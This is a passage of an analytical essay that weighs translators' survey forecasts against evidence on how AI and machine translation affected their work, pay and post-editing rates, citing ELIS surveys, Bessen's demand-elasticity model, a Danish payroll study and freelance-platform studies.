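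These figures are rough. For 2023, the 2024 edition gives an expectation of +25 in one place and describes a drop that implies +14 in another. For 2024, the 2025 edition gives the freelancers' earlier expectation as +12 and the agencies' as +31. ELIS Research doesn't explain the differences. They may arise because the 2025 edition counts a strong increase or decrease double. Whichever figures are used, freelancers expected growth in both years and didn't get it.

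Freelancers forecast better than the agencies that hired them. The gap between what they expected and what they reported was 9 points for freelancers and 21 for agencies in 2021, and 29 points for freelancers and about 60 for agencies in 2023. Agency owners may know more about orders from clients, but freelancers find out sooner when an agency has less work to pass on. Owners who hope to expand or sell their firms may also find it harder to predict a bad year.

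No group forecast prices well. Agencies and freelancers both expected increases for 2022, and after some rises that year many expected them to continue. In early 2023, a net 18 percent of in-house departments and other buyers expected prices to rise, as did about the same net share of freelancers. A year later, a net 6 percent of buyers and a net 2 percent of freelancers reported a fall. ELIS Research found that the decline became more visible in 2024. By then freelancers expected further falls in 2025, while agencies expected prices to be fairly stable.

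Freelancers were also wrong about moving from agencies to direct clients. In 2022 they saw working directly for clients as a major opportunity because it avoids the agency's margin. Direct clients provided about 45 percent of their business in 2021, and a net 17 percent of freelancers expected that share to grow, but it fell to 41 percent. A net 17 percent also expected growth in 2023, but the share did not change. For 2024, a net 15 percent planned an increase, and the share rose to 42 percent.

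The written comments from 2023 were a better guide to what followed than any of these numbers. Freelancers complained about rates and the spread of machine translation, the problems that dominated the next two editions. ELIS Research, which had doubted the comments in 2023, wrote in 2025 that the previous year had confirmed the fears of the two earlier editions. This is the best evidence that translators understood something the numbers did not yet show, though it is weaker than a dated forecast would have been.

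### Lower rates and post-editing

Translators' strongest claim is about post-editing. In 2022, freelancers named its increase as the biggest change in their practice. In 2023, 9 percent said they were starting to do it and 40 percent said they were doing more. Agencies already had ways to pay for it in 2022, when most of those that answered preferred a separate rate per word and others discounted the normal translation rate. ELIS Research thought hourly pay was unlikely to become standard soon.

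Freelancers in 2024 and 2025 described the same consequence, with discounted post-editing replacing better-paid translation. In Quebec, more respondents agreed than disagreed that their work was shifting from translation to post-editing. Many also reported that clients insisted on AI tools.

Like the economists' scores, the translators' answers were only partly a forecast. Post-editing was already common when ELIS Research asked about it in 2022, and agencies were already paying less for it, so translators were partly describing their existing work and pay. They still deserve credit for identifying the part of the change that would spread. An economist reading their answers would have known to watch for a fall in the rate per word, which a task score could not have shown.

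It was easier to forecast when machine translation itself would spread. In 2024, ELIS Research extended the recent trend and expected some form of machine translation or AI in more than half of professional translation by 2025. In the 2025 edition, freelancers and agencies both reported shares above half. Teachers and students were less accurate. In 2022, respondents from training institutions estimated that 55 percent of professional translation already involved machine translation, more than twice the share that working translators reported. In 2024, 49 percent of students thought that machine translation would not dominate professional work until after 2030, if ever, although students' average estimate of its current use was 58 percent.

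Using a machine's draft is different from accepting post-editing work, because a translator can consult software and still charge the full rate. Bowker and Rodrigues report that in the UK survey post-editing made up 23.5 percent of respondents' work on average, and more than half of the work for close to a fifth of them. In a 2022 survey by the French translators' society SFT, 57 percent said they refused post-editing because it was dull or badly paid. These translators knew what was happening and could still afford to refuse the work.

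ELIS Research's figures from agencies also suggest that post-editing may not simply replace translation. In 2024, post-editing grew by 7 percentage points to 27 percent of responding agencies' revenue, while ordinary human translation grew by 5 points to 37 percent and the share from other services fell. The agencies in the 2025 edition were much smaller on average than those in the year before, so part of the shift may come from a change in who answered.

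### Beginners and specialists

Translators also expected machines to take the work that beginners learn on. Trainees used to practise on general, straightforward texts, and Bowker and Rodrigues note that clients increasingly give these to AI. They asked translators how AI tools had affected their willingness to supervise student placements. Of the 48 to whom the question applied, 13 were no longer willing, 10 were less willing, 18 had not changed their minds and 7 were more willing.

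Other small signs point the same way. The French literary translators' association had 867 paid-up or exempt members in March 2026, 23 fewer than the year before. ATLF's *Rapport activités 2025* (2026) attributes the fall mainly to a drop in trainee members. Students who had done an internship expected much less of the market than those who had not. However, BDÜ (2025), the German association of interpreters and translators, reported after its own business survey that quite a few members, especially younger ones, wanted to use the upheaval to make a new start.

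The prediction about specialists has done worse so far. Some freelancers in the 2024 edition expected the market to split into premium human work and industrial-scale machine output, and some said so again in 2025. If this were already happening, more translators should be concentrating on one field. ELIS Research counts respondents as specialised if a single client sector provides more than half of their activity, and this share fell among both freelancers and agencies between 2024 and 2025. Law and finance, both traditional specialist fields, were among the sectors where freelancers' activity performed worst in 2024, and law's share of their work dropped from 11 to 8 percent. Marketing, education, and art and culture did better than average.

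This is not necessarily a refutation. ELIS Research added new sectors to the 2025 questionnaire, which spreads the same work over more categories. A translator who has lost clients may accept any work available, and so look less specialised while hoping to specialise more. Sector is also a poor measure of difficulty, since a standard rental agreement and a cross-border merger contract both count as legal work. A better test would compare routine and demanding texts within one field.

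Many translators are acting on the prediction anyway. In Quebec, specialising in a niche was among the most common strategies for staying in the profession. More than half of the respondents there said their work included general translation, so for many of them specialising would mean starting in a new field mid-career.

### Interpreters are almost missing

These surveys cover mainly translators. Only 6 percent of freelancers in the 2024 edition, about 55 people, worked exclusively as interpreters. The Quebec survey had 2 among the 186 respondents who gave their professional details. ELIS Research's 2022 question about stress combined machine translation and machine interpreting, so the 54 percent who called them a challenge could have meant either.

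The few figures that separate interpreters from translators suggest that interpreters were in a better position before the current wave of AI. In 2022, 20 percent of interpreters supplemented their income with other work, compared with 31 percent of translators, according to Slator. Interpreters' professional bodies remain confident about live speech. CIOL said in 2026 that AI was a long way from being ready or reliable for interpreting, especially in public services and other high-stakes settings. The institute made this forecast about AI's capability at the same event where it admitted that written translation had improved faster than it expected.

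### Who answers, and who has already left

Respondents to these surveys choose to take part, and most hear about them through an association. In the 2025 edition, 70 percent of freelancers belonged to one. ELIS Research warns that the answers "are not objective and verifiable" and reflect the general mood of the market as well as reality. People with a grievance may be more willing to fill in a questionnaire, particularly a long one like Quebec's, which took an average of 37 minutes for those who finished it in a single day.

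Nonresponse could have greatly inflated the Quebec figure. The 29.4 percent is 58 of 197 respondents, and if every member who didn't respond was happy to remain, those 58 would be only 2 percent of the association. That is implausible, but the survey alone can't rule it out or show how far above 2 percent the true share is.

Year-to-year changes are also uncertain because different people answer each time. Freelancers in France made up 9 percent of the ELIS sample in 2024 and 23 percent in 2025, while Italy's share fell from 15 to 9 percent. If French freelancers were worse off than Italian ones, this shift alone would have lowered the average. In the 2023 edition, more than 70 percent of the freelancers who answered had over ten years in the industry, and ELIS Research has repeatedly struggled to reach young professionals. The survey therefore misses many of the people who could best report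 on the loss of beginners' work.

Bias can also run the other way, because people who have left the trade don't answer surveys about it. The results can then look stable while the trade shrinks. Suppose ten freelancers start the year, and two lose all their clients and become teachers. Of the eight who remain, two have more work, two have less and four see no change, so the net figure (the percentage with more work minus the percentage with less) is zero. If the two teachers had also reported having less work, it would have been −20.

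Some of this may be happening. The number of agencies answering ELIS fell from 257 in 2024 to 179 in 2025, and the agencies' association ELIA asked in *Where Did the LSCs Go?* (2025) what the drop might signal about the state of the industry. The number of freelancers answering also fell, from 919 to 654, but 2024 was a record year and only 636 had answered in 2023. A business may not answer because it has closed or because its owner is tired of surveys. The two biases work against each other, and nobody has measured which is larger.

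### Interest and cause

Translators' associations lobby governments and negotiate for their members, so they have an interest in showing that AI is hurting translators. A translator who wants better pay might also exaggerate a loss. The year-ahead forecasts are the best evidence against such exaggeration, because they were for growth in each of four years in which the result fell short, and someone trying to raise the alarm would not have predicted growth.

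Associations have also published results that don't support an alarmist view. The Belgian chamber of translators and interpreters (CBTI) received 114 responses to its *Enquête impact IA sur les métiers de la traduction*. Of the respondents, 31.6 percent reported stable turnover for 2024, slightly under a third reported a rise and slightly over a third a fall. CBTI contrasted this with the common idea that AI was damaging the sector. Agencies benefit from lower freelance rates, but they reported falling activity in the same years as freelancers did. Half of the agencies in the 2025 edition said their revenue had dropped in 2024, by 19 percent on average, and 18 percent said it had risen, by 16 percent on average. If the rest saw no change, the average fall across all the agencies was about 7 percent.

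Agencies reported lower profits but unchanged gross margins (38 percent for translation). ELIS Research described the drop in profits as "perceived", but both answers can be correct because a margin is a percentage of sales. An agency that sells 19 percent less at an unchanged margin earns 19 percent less gross profit.

The cause of the losses is the hardest thing for a survey to establish. In 2023, freelancers faced an energy crisis, political tension and a Hollywood strike that cut subtitling and dubbing work, all during the first wave of ChatGPT use. When ELIS Research asked agencies why activity had declined, 77 percent blamed structural change in the industry, mainly the rapid adoption of language technology. Another 14 percent expected business to return to normal, and 9 percent blamed outside factors such as the world economy. The agencies' answers are informed opinions, but clients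 who stop ordering rarely explain why. Bowker and Rodrigues asked people whether they were thinking of leaving because of AI, so respondents with several reasons for leaving had no way to say so.

Freelancers may also have lost work because it moved from small agencies to larger ones, and some of that loss would have happened without AI. ELIS Research cites an index by Slator in which larger agencies had flat revenue in 2024, while the smaller ones that make up most of the ELIS sample lost business. But freelancers also say that large agencies are the most likely to use machine drafts indiscriminately and to refuse to negotiate. A translator whose work moved to a large agency may therefore have lost it both to that shift and to AI.

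## The case that neither scores nor workers' fears predict jobs

A freelancer whose orders move to a large agency loses income, but the total number of translators may stay the same or even rise. Some economists therefore distrust any job forecast based only on tasks, whether it comes from an exposure score or from workers. They argue that employment depends on what AI can do, but also on how many clients use it, what the rules allow, how employers reorganize the work, and how much more translation people buy once the price falls.

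In US cotton textiles, for example, output per worker rose nearly thirtyfold during the nineteenth century, according to Bessen's *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs* (2019). Consumption of cotton cloth rose a hundredfold, so the industry needed about three times as much labour, whereas someone counting tasks in 1800 might have predicted that only one job in thirty would survive. Productivity kept rising in the twentieth century, but employment fell, partly because of imports. Mills weaving cotton and synthetic fabrics employed over 300,000 US production workers in 1958 and 16,000 in 2011.

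### How demand turns faster work into more or fewer jobs

The price elasticity of demand measures how strongly buyers respond to a change in price. At an elasticity of 1, halving the price doubles the amount people buy, so their total spending stays the same. The same price cut raises total spending if the elasticity is above 1 and lowers it if the elasticity is below 1.

Bessen's model also treats hours of work as the amount customers buy divided by output per hour, but it adds a price. Competition lowers the price in line with productivity, so if output per hour rises by 1 percent, the price falls by about 1 percent. If the price elasticity of demand is ε, customers then buy about ε percent more, and hours of work change by about ε − 1 percent. Employment therefore grows if the elasticity is above 1 and shrinks if it is below 1.

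Suppose clients buy a million words of translation a week at 10 cents a word, and translators produce 500 words an hour. That is 2,000 hours of work at $50 an hour. Software then doubles output to 1,000 words an hour, and competition halves the price to 5 cents, so translators still earn $50 an hour.

| Elasticity of demand | Words bought per week | Hours of work | Compared with before | Clients' spending |
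|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.41 million | 1,414 | 71% | $70,700 |
| 1 | 2 million | 2,000 | 100% | $100,000 |
| 1.5 | 2.83 million | 2,828 | 141% | $141,400 |

The software and the exposure score are the same in every row, so the difference between losing 29 percent of the work and gaining 41 percent comes entirely from the clients.

AI usually saves less time than this. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* reports productivity gains of 15 to 30 percent in most experiments in real workplaces. With a gain of 25 percent, hours would fall by 11 percent at an elasticity of 0.5 and rise by 12 percent at 1.5. Changes that small are easy to confuse with the effects of a recession or a rise in immigration.

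The price may also not follow productivity. If output per hour doubles but clients still pay 60 percent of the old price, the usual charge for post-edited text, they have less reason to order more. The elasticity would then have to be about 1.36, instead of 1, to keep hours level. The price can also fall by more than productivity rises, because post-editing does not always save time, as ITI (2026) notes, citing earlier research. Suppose output rises by half, to 750 words an hour, while the rate falls to 6 cents. At an elasticity of 1, hours of work rise by 11 percent and hourly earnings fall by 10 percent, from $50 to $45. An occupation can therefore add jobs while its members get poorer, which is roughly what happened to US translators and interpreters between 2010 and 2021.

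Elasticity also changes over time. Bessen uses demand for cloth to explain why cotton jobs rose and then fell. When cloth was expensive, many people wanted more than they could afford, so each price cut brought in new buyers. Once most people had the clothes and curtains they wanted, further cuts increased sales only slightly. A forecaster could measure elasticity correctly during one price cut and still mispredict the effect of the next.

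Higher demand also helps workers only if clients still need them to meet it. According to *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (2026), cheaper output raises employment in an occupation only if demand responds strongly to price and technology is a poor substitute for the worker. The paper illustrates the second condition with a formula that gives technology and human labour equal weight and makes them hard to substitute for each other. Starting from equal amounts of both, doubling the technology raises output by only a third, and unlimited technology could at most double it, because the human part becomes the bottleneck. The second condition holds for a sworn translation that needs a person's signature, but not for an online shop's product descriptions, which software can translate from start to finish.

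### Clients who skip the human

The evidence on demand for translation is indirect, but the older evidence is encouraging. Companies and governments produce billions of documents a year and translate only a tiny fraction, according to Understanding AI, so demand has room to grow. The article also cites an estimate by the research firm CSA that worldwide revenue from translation, interpreting and other language services grew by 23 percent after inflation between 2012 and 2022. If the price elasticity of demand were above 1, spending would rise as software made a service cheaper. But trade and migration could also have raised spending, and the figure includes interpreting, where software had done much less to cut the price.

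More recent figures are worse. Slator estimated in a 2026 podcast episode, *Inside the USD 30 Billion Language Solutions and AI Market*, that the market for language services and technology shrank by 2.7 percent in 2025, to $30.85 billion. Revenue fell by 5.1 percent at traditional providers, which mostly sell work that people do or check, and grew by nearly 20 percent at technology platforms. One year of data can't establish an elasticity, but if prices were falling, as freelancers and buyers had reported, clients weren't ordering enough extra human work to make up for it.

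Translation is also sold in several markets with different prices. In 2017 The Economist's *Why translators have the blues* reported fees as low as $13 to $15 per 1,000 words on online marketplaces, compared with about $120 for literary work and $250 at the high end. Online buyers who knew little about languages chose almost purely on price. Such buyers are the most likely to order more translation when prices fall, but also the most likely to stop paying for a person once free software is good enough.

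According to Google, people now use its tools to translate about a trillion words a month. Helen, the freelancer who translates machine manuals, translates 10,000 words a week. At her pace, a trillion words a month would take about 23 million translators. That figure doesn't measure lost jobs, because nearly all of those words would have gone untranslated if someone had to pay for them. Machine translation affects employment only when it handles words that clients would otherwise have paid a person to translate or correct.

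In the example with an elasticity of 1.5, cheaper translation raised demand to 2.83 million words and hours to 141 percent of their old level. If clients accept unedited output for 29 percent of those words, hours return to their old level. If they accept it for half, hours fall to 71 percent of that level, the same as with an elasticity of 0.5 and a human checking every word. Bessen's model excludes this kind of complete replacement, which Bessen considered rare, and covers only technology that makes workers more productive. The model also assumes that the product has no close substitute, or that the substitute's price barely changes. That assumption fails for translation because unedited machine output costs almost nothing and improves every year.

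Once AI can do a job without a person, a demand elasticity above 1 may not be enough to protect employment. *Displacement Is Endogenous* (2026) simulates a labour market in which firms can fill positions with people or AI workers. At an elasticity of 1.5, unemployment rose by 7.2 percentage points, with reduced hiring accounting for about three-fifths of the lost jobs and layoffs for the rest. Displacement nearly vanished only at elasticities of 4 and 8. The simulation can't establish translation's elasticity, but it undermines the rule that demand only has to grow faster than productivity for jobs to survive.

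It is also unclear how widely businesses will adopt AI translation. In a survey by DeepL, which sells translation software, 35 percent of businesses still relied entirely on manual translation, 33 percent used older automation with human review, and 17 percent used newer AI tools, as reported in TechIntelPro's *DeepL 2026 Language AI Report* (2026). DeepL profits if businesses think they are behind in adopting AI, but if the figures are roughly right, many clients have yet to decide whether they need a person.

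### Why translators still had jobs in 2024

In June 2024 Greg Rosalsky of *Planet Money*, from the US broadcaster NPR, tried to explain why AI had not destroyed the jobs of translators and interpreters. His article, *If AI is so good, why are there still so many jobs for translators?*, reported that their number in the US had grown by 49 percent between 2008 and 2018, largely because of globalisation, and by 11 percent between 2020 and 2023 on a different measure.

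The people Rosalsky interviewed gave several reasons. Duolingo, a language-learning app, had recently cut about 10 percent of its contractors, including translators. But its chief executive, Luis von Ahn, said it still paid people to translate every button in the app, where a mistake would be serious, and to check the machine's work on its courses. Representatives of the American Translators Association mentioned legal and medical texts, and a civil rights law that requires courts and schools to provide language services. Von Ahn also believed there was "a lot more demand" for translation because people working with software had made it much cheaper.

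Daron Acemoglu, an economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), gave the simpler reason that AI was "not that reliable". He called translation one of the best test cases for AI's ability to take over human jobs, and thought AI had not passed.

Of these explanations, Acemoglu's judgment of quality became outdated fastest. By 2025, the best model at the annual machine translation contest at least matched commissioned human translations in most language pairs. Von Ahn's point about demand has also weakened. European freelancers reported less work for 2023 and less again for 2024. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues describe research on online freelance platforms in which translators' earnings fell after Google Translate improved, while prices changed little, so most of the loss must have come from fewer orders.

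The headline's claim has held up better, since the occupation still had more than 70,000 US jobs in 2025. But the Bureau of Labor Statistics has halved its ten-year growth projection from the figure of about 4 percent that Rosalsky gave. Acemoglu also forecast that if AI let more people translate more text, the price would fall and most translators would earn less, except perhaps an elite such as literary translators and diplomatic interpreters. The falling rates that freelancers reported in 2024 fit this forecast, which didn't depend on AI being good enough to work alone.

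A year earlier, two publications based on the same study had suggested that translators were safe. *Not lost in translation*, by Borgonovi, Hervé and Seitz (2023), was a working paper from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich countries. It used data from Lightcast, a company that collects online job advertisements. Lightcast's press release about the paper, *AI is a Partner for Language Translators, Not a Replacement* (2023), said that translators "aren't being replaced by AI".

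*How AI Affected Translation and Language Professionals* (Marques, 2023), a summary on Lightcast's website, describes a count of online vacancies for translators and interpreters in ten countries from 2015 to 2019. The number of vacancies changed little overall in the English-speaking countries, although it fell considerably in the United Kingdom between 2016 and 2017. It rose in France, Germany and Italy but not in Sweden. The skills employers asked for changed more. Across those four countries, the share of advertisements that mentioned core AI skills rose from 1.4 to 3.6 percent. In the English-speaking countries, the average advertisement listed 8 skills in 2015 and 12 in 2019, and more than 4.5 percent of advertisements in 2019 asked for editing or post-editing.

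This was good evidence that neural machine translation had not caused a collapse in hiring during its first three years, but the data ended three years before ChatGPT appeared, so it was poor evidence about 2023. Vacancies also measure only how many people employers want to hire, so they wouldn't show that an agency was sending Helen half as many words. OECD's *Bridging language barriers* (2023), which summarised the same research, was more cautious than the press release. It reported growing concern that the shift towards post-editing could lower wages, and it repeated translators' complaint that clients overestimated the quality of machine output. It also cited an official projection that US employment in the occupation would grow by around 20 percent between 2021 and 2031, ten times the growth that the bureau now expects for 2025 to 2035.

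### The Danish payroll study

The strongest evidence for this view comes from occupations where language models, unlike machine translation, were new. In *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) worked with Denmark's statistics office to survey workers about their use of AI chatbots at work. They invited 115,000 workers to each of two surveys, in late 2023 and late 2024, and received about 25,000 complete responses each time. The 2024 responses came from 7,000 workplaces. Because the office knew who the respondents were, the researchers could link their answers to monthly payroll records of earnings, hours and occupation up to December 2024.

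The sample covered 11 occupations: teachers, journalists, software developers, office clerks, accountants, lawyers and other legal staff, financial advisors, and workers in marketing, human resources, IT support and customer support. It did not include translators or interpreters. To qualify, an occupation needed at least one task that Eloundou and colleagues had rated as directly exposed, a clear code in the official classification, and enough workers to analyse. Translators easily meet the first condition, so Denmark may have too few of them. The closest occupations in the sample are journalists and marketing workers, who write for a living but mostly don't translate.

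By late 2024 employers had largely accepted chatbots. About 43 percent of workers said their employer encouraged using chatbots, 21 percent said it allowed them, and 6 percent said it banned them. Where employers did nothing to promote chatbots, 41 percent of workers had tried them at work and 7 percent used them daily. Where employers encouraged their use, bought a company version and provided training, 93 percent had tried them and 28 percent used them daily. In this last group, 19 percent reported saving more than an hour a day.

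Chatbot users earned more than similar colleagues who didn't use chatbots, by about 9 percent where the employer encouraged chatbots and 4 percent where it didn't. But payroll records show that these workers already earned more before ChatGPT existed. Humlum and Vestergaard therefore used difference-in-differences, comparing how the earnings of users and non-users in the same occupation changed after November 2022. On average, the two groups' earnings changed by the same amount, and the estimates rule out an effect larger than 2 percent in either direction. The result was the same for recorded hours, for daily users and for people who said they saved more than an hour a day. An earlier version from May 2025, *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, reached the same conclusion and ruled out effects above 1 percent.

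Workers agreed with the payroll data. When asked directly, 97.7 percent of chatbot users said the tools had not affected their earnings.

Total hours at workplaces that encouraged chatbots also changed no differently from hours elsewhere, again within 2 percent. Early-career employment had fallen in several of the 11 occupations, including software development and customer support, but workplaces that encouraged chatbots had not cut beginners' share of jobs more than the others. Even at the edge of the margin of error, chatbot use could explain about 0.14 percentage points of a total fall of 0.6, or less than a quarter.

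Most users (85 percent) spent the saved time on other tasks in the same job. Some had new tasks, such as checking AI output for errors or, for teachers, spotting homework written by a chatbot. About 8 percent of users reported new tasks where employers did not promote chatbots, and about twice that share did where employers promoted them. Chatbot users were also somewhat more likely to have moved into a new occupation, especially IT support. The earnings of those who moved grew 12 percentage points faster than those of other Danish workers, but too few moved to raise the average.

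### What the Danish result leaves open

Two years is a short time in which to judge AI's effect on jobs. A study of US translators that ended in 2018, two years after Google introduced neural translation, would have found a growing occupation. The Danish data also end in December 2024, before the much more capable AI agents of 2025 and 2026. Humlum and Vestergaard suggest that companies may still be early in reorganising work, when costs come before measurable gains, as happened with earlier technologies such as computers.

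The payroll records also cover only employees, and many translators are freelancers. If a Danish marketing department stops hiring a freelancer to translate its brochures and uses a chatbot instead, its staff keep their pay and hours. The freelancer's lost work does not appear in the data, so the study records no effect.

An average can also hide a heavy loss in a small group. Suppose translators had been in the sample and made up 3 percent of it, and chatbots had cut their earnings by 30 percent. Average earnings across the sample would have fallen by 0.9 percent, less than the 2 percent that the study can detect. Humlum and Vestergaard also estimated the effect in each of the 11 occupations separately and found none that was significant, but they warn that these estimates are much less precise.

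The hardest objection is that difference-in-differences compares chatbot users with non-users, so it misses any change that affected both groups. Humlum and Vestergaard call this the "missing intercept" and give reasons to think it is small. Almost all non-users said that AI had not affected their earnings, and the 11 occupations kept a stable share, about 20 percent, of all hours and earnings in Denmark. Comparing whole occupations partly avoids this problem. *The (Short-Term) Effects of Large Language Models on Unemployment and Earnings* (Chen, Kane and colleagues, 2025) does this for the United States and finds that earnings in highly exposed occupations rose after ChatGPT's release.

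These answers are convincing for teachers and accountants, whose pay doesn't depend on a market price per word, but would be less convincing for translators. An agency that can get machine drafts corrected for 6 cents a word has less reason to pay 10 cents to a translator who refuses to use them. If it cuts both rates, comparing translators who correct machine drafts with those who don't would show no effect, even though all of them were earning less.

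## Did freelance translators' work and pay fall as forecast?

Researchers can avoid part of this problem by studying freelance platforms, websites such as Upwork and Fiverr where clients post jobs and freelancers bid. Platform records cover translators who use AI and those who don't, and researchers can compare both groups with people in trades that AI has barely affected.

Changes in demand should also appear early on freelance platforms. An employer has to dismiss a staff translator to stop paying them, while a client on a platform just doesn't post the next job. *Has ChatGPT affected online labour demand?*, from the Online Labour Observatory, which produces an index of online freelance work, argues that demand on platforms therefore changes faster and more sharply than in ordinary employment.

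But only some translation work goes through platforms. Helen, the freelancer who translates machine manuals, gets her work from an agency, so none of it would appear in these records. A job that a client emails to a translator they already know wouldn't appear either.

### From Google Translate to ChatGPT

Google's move to neural translation gave researchers their first test. The working paper *AI-Driven Labor Substitution*, by Yilmaz and co-authors, compared language pairs and found that both the number and the value of sales fell, across the market and for individual translators. The fall for individual translators matters because a market can also shrink when some translators leave and the rest keep all their work.

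The journal version, *AI-Driven Human Task Substitution*, repeats the analysis for ChatGPT, using 2022 and 2023 sales from the same market. Google's neural system had no detectable effect on demand for transcreation, such as rewriting a slogan for another culture. ChatGPT reduced demand for transcreation and regular translation by similar amounts, and by much more than Google's system had.

Translators had expected machines to take over routine texts first, and neural machine translation did so on this platform. A translator who moved into creative work in 2017 for that reason would have done well for about five years, but the move no longer helped after ChatGPT was released.

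### Translators' earnings after ChatGPT

Qiao, Rui and Xiong (2023) give the most detailed figures for translators in *AI and Jobs: Has the Inflection Point Arrived?*. They collected the work histories of 7,181 translators and 6,293 construction designers on one popular platform. They chose construction design for comparison because Eloundou and colleagues had rated it among the industries that ChatGPT would affect least. They paired translators with designers who had similar experience, prices and client ratings, which left 2,276 people. The study compares May to October 2022 with January to October 2023. It leaves out November and December 2022 because ChatGPT appeared then and the holidays distort demand.

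After ChatGPT's release, translators accepted 9.0 percent fewer translation jobs, and earned 29.7 percent less from them, than if they had followed the same trend as designers. The two groups had moved together in the six months before the release. The gap in jobs grew from about 7 percent in January 2023 to about 12 percent by September, perhaps because clients needed time to find out whether ChatGPT's translations were good enough.

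The 29.7 percent figure is the largest of three estimates of the fall in earnings. The estimate was 24 percent when Qiao and colleagues allowed each trade its own time trend. It was 15 percent with a synthetic control, which weights the designers so that together they track translators as closely as possible before the release. With that method, the estimated fall in jobs was 5 percent.

Earnings fell much more than jobs, but this doesn't establish that the price of each job collapsed. In the full sample, only 17,449 of 91,744 monthly records for translators include a price, so in most months most translators had no translation job. The study uses logarithms, and because zero has no logarithm, the usual remedy is to add 1 to every figure first. If a translator loses their only job of the month, worth $200, the logarithm for jobs then falls by 0.7 and the one for earnings by 5.3. Earnings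 can therefore appear to fall much further than jobs even when prices haven't changed. Stable prices would fit the research on Google Translate, in which translators' earnings fell while prices changed little.

The comparison group is another weak point. Qiao and colleagues ran the same analysis on 12 other kinds of freelance work and found gains in ten. Photographers' earnings apparently rose by 177 percent relative to construction designers', which ChatGPT is unlikely to have caused. Construction designers may have had a bad 2023, or the use of logarithms may exaggerate changes in earnings. If construction designers were losing work for reasons unrelated to ChatGPT, every other trade looks better than it was, and the true loss to translators was larger than the estimate.

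### Why the same technology helped web developers

Web developers on the platform got 6.4 percent more jobs after ChatGPT, and their earnings rose by about 66 percent. Qiao and colleagues explain the contrast with a model in which AI lowers both the cost of doing a job and the demand for freelancers. The cost falls from c to (1 − a)c, where a is the share of the tasks that AI can complete. Demand, S(a), falls because some clients use AI instead of hiring anyone. Each freelancer's volume of work is proportional to S(a) − (1 − a)c. It rises as AI improves until further improvement reduces demand by more than it reduces the cost of a job, and then it falls.

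Suppose c is 40 and S(a) is 100 − 60a². Without AI, the formula gives 60. When AI can do a third of the tasks, the formula gives 66.7, so freelancers have 11 percent more work than without AI. When AI can do two-thirds, the result is 60 again. When AI can do everything, the result is 40, a third less than without AI.

An exposure score estimates something close to a but not S(a), so two trades with the same score can move in opposite directions. The model can't provide a forecast either, because it doesn't give the turning point for any occupation, as Qiao and colleagues acknowledge.

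### Writing, editing and other exposed work

Business writers on the same platform did about as badly as translators. They accepted 7.6 percent fewer jobs and earned 32 percent less than the designers' trend implied, and clients filled 24 percent fewer writing jobs. Qiao and colleagues couldn't calculate the last figure for translation because the platform limits how many records outsiders can retrieve.

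Other researchers found smaller losses. *Is generative AI a job killer?*, from the US research institute Brookings, describes a study in which freelancers in writing, editing and other work exposed to AI had 2 percent fewer contracts and earned 5 percent less after ChatGPT's release. Demirci and colleagues analysed nearly two million job postings from 61 countries between July 2021 and July 2023, according to TechRadar's *ChatGPT has caused a massive drop in demand for online digital freelancers*. Postings for writing and coding jobs that are easy to automate fell by 21 percent relative to those for more manual work.

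The Oxford Internet Institute's *The winners and losers of generative AI in the freelance job market* (2025) describes a still larger study, in which Teutloff and colleagues used over three million postings to compare skills that AI can replace with skills it doesn't affect. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues, two of whom worked on that study, estimate that demand for replaceable skills such as writing and translation fell by 20 to 50 percent. Demand fell most for short-term jobs, according to a summary in *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (2025).

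| Study | What it measured | Compared with | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yilmaz and co-authors, 2016–17 | value of translation sales | language pairs without the upgrade | about −30% |
| Qiao and colleagues, 2022–23 | translation jobs per freelancer | construction designers | −5% to −9% |
| The same | earnings from translation | construction designers | −15% to −30% |
| The same | earnings from business writing | construction designers | −32% |
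| Study described by Brookings | contracts and earnings in exposed work | less exposed work | −2% and −5% |
| Demirci and colleagues, 2021–23 | postings for writing and coding | more manual work | −21% |
| Teutloff and colleagues | demand for replaceable skills | unaffected skills | −20% to −50% |

The estimates differ partly because some teams defined the affected work more broadly than others. If a tenth of a broad group does repetitive writing or translation and loses 30 percent of its jobs, while nobody else loses any, the group's average falls by 3 percent. *AI-Driven Transformation of Digital Platform Work* (2026), a study of Kenyan freelancers, criticizes earlier platform research for comparing broad submarkets, such as text and programming, and overlooking differences between tasks within an occupation. The teams also measured different outcomes. When a client stops posting jobs,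 the number of postings falls at once, but an established freelancer may replace the lost job with another and lose little income.

Every team found a fall in writing and translation work, but their results for coding conflict. Demirci and colleagues found fewer postings, Qiao and colleagues found more work for web developers, and the Online Labour Observatory found no clear change in software and technology jobs.

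### What the Online Labour Index shows

The observatory's Online Labour Index is a simpler measure. Its software counted new projects on the main English-language platforms and, from 2020, on some Spanish- and Russian-language ones, with the daily average for June 2016 set at 100. According to the Financial Times' *How AI has de-skilled translation* (2026), an edition of its newsletter on AI and work, new translation projects fell by almost 50 percent in the two years after ChatGPT's launch.

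The observatory's own article reports a much smaller fall, with demand for writing and translation together about 10 percent below its average before ChatGPT. The two figures are compatible in principle. If translation projects fell in a straight line from 100 to 50, they would average 75 over the period, 25 percent below where they started. If translation also made up 40 percent of the combined category and writing didn't change, the category would be down 10 percent. But other researchers found that writing fell too, so this can't be the full explanation. The average before ChatGPT may also include quieter years before the pandemic, which would make the later fall look smaller.

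The index has no comparison group, so it shows how much demand changed but not why. According to the Online Labour Observatory's *Decoding the Online Labour Index (2016–2024)*, the team lost access to the data it needed and stopped collecting in September 2024, 22 months after ChatGPT's release. The index therefore has no figures for 2025 and 2026, when machine translation came to match commissioned human work in many languages. The observatory considers the counts of new projects reasonably comparable over time, especially from 2021, although changes to the software and to the platforms' websites caused some fluctuations.

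### What agencies pay for post-editing

Agencies sell most of their translation outside the platforms, and evidence on what they pay translators comes mainly from interviews. Petr Čermoch, who subtitles television programmes from English into Czech, told the Financial Times that one large agency cut the rate it offered from $5 to $1.50 per minute of video when it switched to post-editing. A translator of legal, financial and academic texts between Spanish, English and Estonian said agencies in her field cut their rates per word by about half.

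Subtitlers must work much faster to make up for a cut of this size. Suppose a 45-minute episode takes ten hours to subtitle from scratch. At $5 a minute it pays $225, or $22.50 an hour. At $1.50 a minute it pays $67.50, so the subtitler has to finish in three hours to earn the same hourly rate. Mark Rawson, who translates between English and Chinese in Taiwan, said that careful checking is "two or three times harder than pure translation work", because he has to examine the original and the draft together. If he is right, many post-editors must either accept much lower hourly pay or check less carefully.

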